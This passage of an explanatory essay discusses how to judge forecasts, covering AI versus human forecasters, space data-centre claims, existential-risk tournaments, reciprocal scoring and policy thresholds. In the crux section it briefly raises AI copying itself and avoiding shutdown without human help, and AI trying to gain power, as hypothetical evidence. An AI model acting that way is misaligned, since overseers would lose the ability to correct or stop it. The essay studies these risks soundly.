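Good Judgment is less careful with evidence in its own favour. *Not So Fast* describes two occasions when superforecasters beat the market on US interest rates and none when they lost. In February, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a survey had left out forecasters' doubts about what an AI victory would mean. The summary was much shorter than the full report, but it did mention that people debated how significant the achievement would be.

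A striking result may also benefit the institute by drawing attention to its test. Companies that sell AI forecasting, such as Lightning Rod, have a commercial reason to repeat the claim.

The best way to settle the dispute is to give both sides new questions at the same time. Metaculus has done that. It works with both human professionals and makers of AI forecasters, so it has less reason to favour either. In spring 2025 its professionals beat a team of the best AI forecasters by 20 points per question. A year later the gap was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it had fallen to 0.26 by summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still individually did better than every AI. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier results, in which the professionals led "by a large margin", but that lead had disappeared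 by September.

So the institute's conclusion looks roughly right for short-range questions, even though its critics found weaknesses in its method. Nobody has yet run the contest that Good Judgment wants, with superforecasters discussing and updating their forecasts on questions that decision-makers choose. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well it does on other kinds, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election.

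### A short procedure

These signs can be turned into six steps, which take perhaps an hour for an important claim.

1. Write the claim down with a date and a number. If the speaker gave neither, note what is missing and don't fill it in for them.
2. Decide which parts of the claim the speaker has worked on, and ignore their confidence about the rest.
3. Look for their earlier forecasts on similar questions, especially the ones that failed.
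4. Check one calculation, then change its most doubtful assumption.
5. Ask what the speaker gains, and whether they would say the same thing if it were false.
6. Find a specialist who gains nothing from the claim, or would lose by it, and see which parts they accept.

Parrack and Moorhouse quote Musk, the enthusiastic source here, as saying that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. The sceptical source is Tony Pan, a company founder, who argues in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (World Economic Forum, 2026) that cooling may be the industry's biggest obstacle.

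| Step | Musk | Pan |
|---|---|---|
| Date and number | Early 2029, but he doesn't say whose costs count | Neither |
| Relevant part | Rockets and satellites | Heat |
| Earlier forecasts | None of his nine best-known space promises came true on time | None given |
| Calculation | Correct on radiator temperature, but SpaceX's launch costs are private | Correct on radiator area, doubtful on weight |
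| Interest | Very large | None obvious, apart from readers' attention |
| Other specialists | Accept that it can work, but not the date | Accept that cooling is hard, but not that it rules out the idea |

Musk has said that running chips 20% hotter, measured in kelvins, would halve the radiator's mass. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, and 1.2⁴ is 2.07, so he is right about the radiator. Pan replies that chips would have to run 50–70 °C hotter, which today's chips can't survive. That is a good objection to running chips hotter, but Turyshev's design doesn't require hotter chips.

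Pan calculates that one megawatt of computing needs about 1,600 square metres of radiator, because each square metre gives off 633 watts. The division is correct. The 633-watt figure comes from a white paper by Starcloud, a company that wants to build these data centres. Parrack and Moorhouse used the same figure until readers corrected it. Their corrected figure of 522 watts gives an area of about 1,900 square metres, so Pan's case is slightly stronger than he realised.

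His estimate of the weight is much weaker. The International Space Station's radiators weigh about 7 tonnes and get rid of 70 kilowatts, so he reckons that a megawatt would need 100 tonnes. Turyshev's estimate is 12.5 tonnes, an eighth as much, partly because his radiator runs hotter. Turyshev's radiator is only a design, while the station's already exist, but a sceptic who assumes that engineers couldn't improve on hardware built for another purpose should explain why.

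Pan also objects that satellites in low orbit pass in and out of the Earth's shadow about every 90 minutes. That is true of many satellites, but the objection doesn't apply to most of the proposals, because their satellites would avoid the shadow by following the boundary between day and night.

The investor should take Musk seriously on whether SpaceX can eventually build the satellites, and Pan on why cooling them will be awkward. Neither gives her much reason to change her estimate for early 2029. She would learn more from Parrack and Moorhouse, who gave dates, made them conditional on Starship's progress, published their working and accepted a correction.

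### When the interested source was right

In 2025 a reader following the same procedure would have trusted Bridson over Hassabis on the Millennium Prize problems, although Hassabis came much closer to being right. Bridson had no AI to sell, while Hassabis had a company to promote and showed no calculation. Only the first step favoured Hassabis, because he gave a date.

The procedure fails in such cases because the people with the best information also have the most to gain. AI companies could see what their unreleased models were doing, which most mathematicians couldn't. Hassabis may have been partly lucky, since the Navier–Stokes proof surprised even OpenAI's researchers.

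Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that by October 2025 the statistician Nate Silver had predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two years. Silver is famous for his election forecasts, but Cowen was much closer. The companies selling AI forecasters were also closer than Silver.

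A listener can avoid part of this mistake by remembering that a claim from a source who stands to gain from it is weak evidence, not evidence for the opposite. Some of LEAP's panellists may have overlooked this when they dismissed Hassabis's forecast as publicity.

It also helps to separate what a company says from what it has shown. After the 2025 Olympiad, for example, people could examine the AI systems' solutions whatever they thought of the companies' motives, and those solutions deserved more weight than Hassabis's or Bridson's opinion.

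But being right about mathematics doesn't make AI companies trustworthy about everything. AI Forecast Ledger lists four misses, including Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Both men knew their own systems well, but their deadlines also depended on how quickly other companies would change the way they worked, which nobody could see from inside an AI laboratory.

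## What can be done when no track record can exist?

Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about human extinction, and no one would be left to score a forecast that came true. People alive today are also unlikely to learn whether anyone ever dismantles Mercury. Philip Tetlock has collected a few forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead, the last of which can be scored in 2097. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a fair long-range question must be neither too easy nor hopeless, like naming the US president 25 years from now. Slow changes such as the spread of nuclear weapons suit this purpose because they have happened before, unlike superintelligence or engineering across the solar system.

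### Four months of argument

The short-range results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts, but the tournament's organisers were mainly interested in the rest of the century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them within their own group, and finally in groups that mixed experts and superforecasters. They could earn money for persuading others.

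The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts in the first two rows below. The last row compares superforecasters with AI experts only.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

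The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. People within each group also disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Four months of discussion hardly changed these figures. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly, decades from now, would also make ordinary short-term forecasts. The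 overestimate is harder to explain away, and could mean that these participants mostly talk to people who share their fears.

Some participants blamed the format in comments on the institute's announcement. One doubted that written threads were suited to such complicated arguments, and another said they had often waited more than a week for a reply.

A question's wording may also affect the estimates a great deal. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. A staff member at the institute expects wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament didn't test this.

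### Did the better forecasters worry less?

Once 38 of the short-range questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate participants didn't lean towards either side on the long-range risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In this tournament, forecasters with better records didn't tend to give lower estimates. That removes a popular argument for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, which is that superforecasters have better records. The popular argument for the experts' high estimates is that the experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, but it rests on four questions that mostly measured the same thing.

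The result doesn't prove that skill at forecasting is useless for long-range questions. The participants were all similar in accuracy, and luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions. Random error in a measurement hides real correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

Suppose that only 20% of the variation was due to skill, and that the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk was 0.3. The expected correlation in the data would be 0.13. In a study of 169 people, the result would not be statistically significant more often than not.

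The result also doesn't show that the two groups are equally likely to be right, or that the truth lies between them. Both groups' estimates could be far too high or far too low. More questions will have answers in 2030, which will help to measure skill, but 2100 will still be seventy years away.

Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Few people are experts on all three, so some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from differences in people's general sense of how fragile the world is.

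### Twenty-two people look for a crux

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, this time with video calls as well as written discussion. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

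The Forecasting Research Institute asked a concerned group and a sceptical group about the risk of an "existential catastrophe", which it defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

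The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted ones that would mostly resolve by 2030. To test a possible crux, a person has to say how likely the event is, and what they would think of the long-range risk if it did or didn't happen. Their present estimate should be the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(event) × *P*(catastrophe if event) + *P*(no event) × *P*(catastrophe if no event)

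For example, a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might see a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event didn't happen, they should raise their estimate to 29.7%. At least half the people in each group had a question about as informative as this one. By the institute's measure, learning the answer would give them at least 5–10% as much information as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

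One of the best questions for bringing the groups' views closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, show why it is so hard to do better. Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of the METR finding at 50%. She would go to 25% if it happened and 15% if it didn't. Ben puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the finding at 1%, and he would go to 1% if it happened. If METR finds nothing by 2030, the gap between them shrinks from about 20 points to 15. If METR does find the ability, both become more worried and the gap grows to 24. If Ana and Ben had agreed on how likely the finding was, the possible changes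 in the gap would have averaged out to zero, so neither could have expected it to shrink.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI actually trying to gain power. Much-debated questions about AI's effect on the economy weren't strong cruxes for either group.

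The two groups agreed much more about the distant future.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

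Much of the dispute is therefore about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

Cruxes could also be useful for space-scale claims. People who think we will dismantle Mercury and people who don't could both say how their views would change if, by 2035, engineers built a small factory that made most of its own parts. If an enthusiast would be just as confident without such a factory, their confidence isn't based on near-term engineering, and it would be fair to ask what it is based on.

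### Scoring forecasters against each other

If nobody can compare a forecast with the outcome, organisers can compare it with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. Forecasters don't know what the other group will say, so their best guide should be a careful estimate of the truth, which the other group is presumably trying to make too.

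The obvious weakness is that this is circular. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if their forecasts of pandemic deaths over the next century match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. The problem goes away if everyone knows that Anna always works hard and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer. That belief is reasonable for next month's oil price, but the tournament gave little reason to hold it about extinction.

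In an experiment with 1,284 people, the method worked well on ten questions about topics such as the weather, share prices and Covid cases, whose answers were known less than four weeks later. People rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. The first group did slightly worse than the second on another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates. So the method can make people try harder where there is evidence to find.

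The method can also penalise a domain expert for knowing something that others don't. Suppose a forecaster gives weight *a* to being right and weight *b* to matching the others. Her best answer is then

(*a* × her own estimate + *b* × her guess at the others' average) / (*a* + *b*)

A forecaster who thinks the probability is 30%, expects the others to say 3% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer about 10%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But such teams help only with facts that outsiders can find and recognise, which rules out much of what a specialist learns from experience.

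In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because people who share a mistake will predict one another's forecasts very well. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using scores for predicting others' forecasts alongside ordinary accuracy, for instance to judge which questions and explanations are useful. They argue that this would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

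### A vote that looked like a probability

The LEAP panel dealt with the lack of a clear outcome in another way, by having its members vote on one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) quotes the question, which asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI's progress. The first version of LEAP's report presented the average answers, 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, as the chances of those scenarios, although they are predicted shares of a vote.

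Two people with very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress can predict the same share of the panel's vote for it. One thinks it has a 10% chance, and expects 50% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their prediction is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20%, or 23%. The other thinks it has a 40% chance, and expects 50% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Their prediction is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, which is also 23%.

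At least one respondent later said he had answered the wrong question, so even the corrected description may not match what everyone meant. The institute changed the wording after readers complained. It defended the original question because the organisers can score predictions of a vote, while people in 2030 may still argue about how fast AI has progressed. It could have asked both questions, one to learn what the experts believed and the other to score them.

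*A major flaw* also objects that the "slow" scenario already assumes a great deal of progress. Someone who expected almost none could only choose the option nearest to their view.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore all these estimates of extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to AI causing human extinction. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how an impact's size relates to its frequency, but there is no such theory for AI.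 That leaves personal judgement, which the forecaster can defend only with a track record.

No track record could be long enough, because errors about very rare events barely change ordinary scores. Suppose two forecasters always know the exact probability of an event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart reliably would take around a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

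Scoring rules may also lead uncertain forecasters to report higher probabilities. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, which is about 0.5%, or half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI benchmarks and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build up track records on them. They object to the extinction estimates mainly on political grounds. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a 3% estimate from skilled forecasters doesn't provide one.

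Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, which is a forecast without a number. Hickman works for Metaculus and used to work for the institute, so she has an interest in forecasting, but anyone can check this point. She adds that numbers make changes of opinion visible. Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it isn't much help with forecasts for 2100, because the outcome in Ukraine was known within weeks.

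A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since people who can't estimate a risk can't know that it is small either. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others' freedom. This is a political view, and better forecasts wouldn't show whether it is right.

Governments may not need an exact figure anyway. A precaution that costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L* is worth its price if the probability of the loss is above

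*C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion, removes 1% of the risk, and protects against a loss that voters value at $100 trillion. It is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%, and even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is above that. If the precaution cost $20 billion, the threshold would be 2%. The tournament's AI experts would then support buying it and its superforecasters would not, so the disagreement matters only for the more expensive precautions. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought that a 1% risk of losing most of humanity justified the same response as a 25% risk.

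The formula also shows what Narayanan and Kapoor fear about such calculations. If someone counts extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives, the threshold falls to zero and any precaution seems worth taking.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, suggests that governments use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report recommends naming in advance the events that should make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects that would take a person several weeks. A government can watch for such events without accepting anyone's forecast for 2100. If METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate keep growing as fast as they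 have recently, the longest will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, by about the middle of 2027.

### Who chooses to study the risk?

People who fear a technology or have high hopes for it are more likely to make a career of it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer scientists think AI could destroy humanity. If 30% of them go into AI safety, and 2% of the other 900 do, the field will have 30 worried members and 18 unworried ones. A survey of its experts would find that 63% were worried, compared with 10% of computer scientists overall, even if nobody had changed their mind. Similarly, people who dreamed of living on Mars as children are probably common among those who now study how to warm the planet.

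The 2022 tournament had this problem. Its organisers advertised for participants with a post on the effective altruism forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement that has long worried about AI, and about 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones who cared most.

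Some researchers say that their samples are probably skewed. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts whether computers will ever have subjective experience. The median expert gave a 65% chance that someone will create such a computer by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider the subject important were probably over-represented, and they put more weight on the experts' reasons than on their estimates.

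Selection into the field doesn't show that the experts are wrong. Some may have entered it because they read the arguments and found them convincing, as people should if the arguments are good. The sceptics of 2023 are a partial test, since they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views. But the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism, and superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where expecting little change is usually right. They may be as predisposed to expect slow change as the concerned group are to expect sudden change.

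### Should they split the difference?

Philosophers have asked what two people should do when they disagree despite being equally well informed and equally good at reasoning. David Christensen gave the best-known example in 2007. Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither has good reason to trust their own answer more, so both should become much less confident. Adam Elga defended a similar rule the same year. Before looking at the details of a dispute, a person should estimate their chance of being the one who is right if the two disagree. If that chance is 50%, they should give both views equal weight.

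Thomas Kelly and others object that this ignores the evidence itself. If one friend added up correctly and the other made a mistake, the first had good grounds for her answer and shouldn't have to give up half her confidence because of the other's error. The difficulty is that both friends think they added up correctly.

Elga's rule may not apply to the dispute about AI. He accepted that in complicated moral and political disputes, people disagree about so many related matters that neither side has reason to regard the other as an equal. The concerned group and the sceptics are in much the same position, since they disagree about how fast the world changes and whether to trust long theoretical arguments. Even if they agreed to split the difference, they would have to choose how. The plain average of their estimates, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%.

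An outsider can learn more by looking at where the two groups disagree. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that very capable AI will exist by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, their forecasts imply that the chance of catastrophe once it exists is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The project identified three other disagreements that matter here: whether AI systems will often develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and whether society would respond well enough. If the gap were spread equally across these three questions, the concerned group would give the dangerous answer to each an average probability of 61%, and the sceptics 11%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives each group's figure. Three fairly ordinary disagreements can therefore produce a gap that looks absurd in the final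 numbers.

These questions also have different experts. Machine-learning researchers know most about how AI systems acquire goals, but biologists and emergency planners know more about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Neither group has special knowledge of how governments would react. The outsider should still be careful when multiplying the three answers, because they may depend on each other.

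News can change the answer on one step without affecting the others. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 project. Three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.
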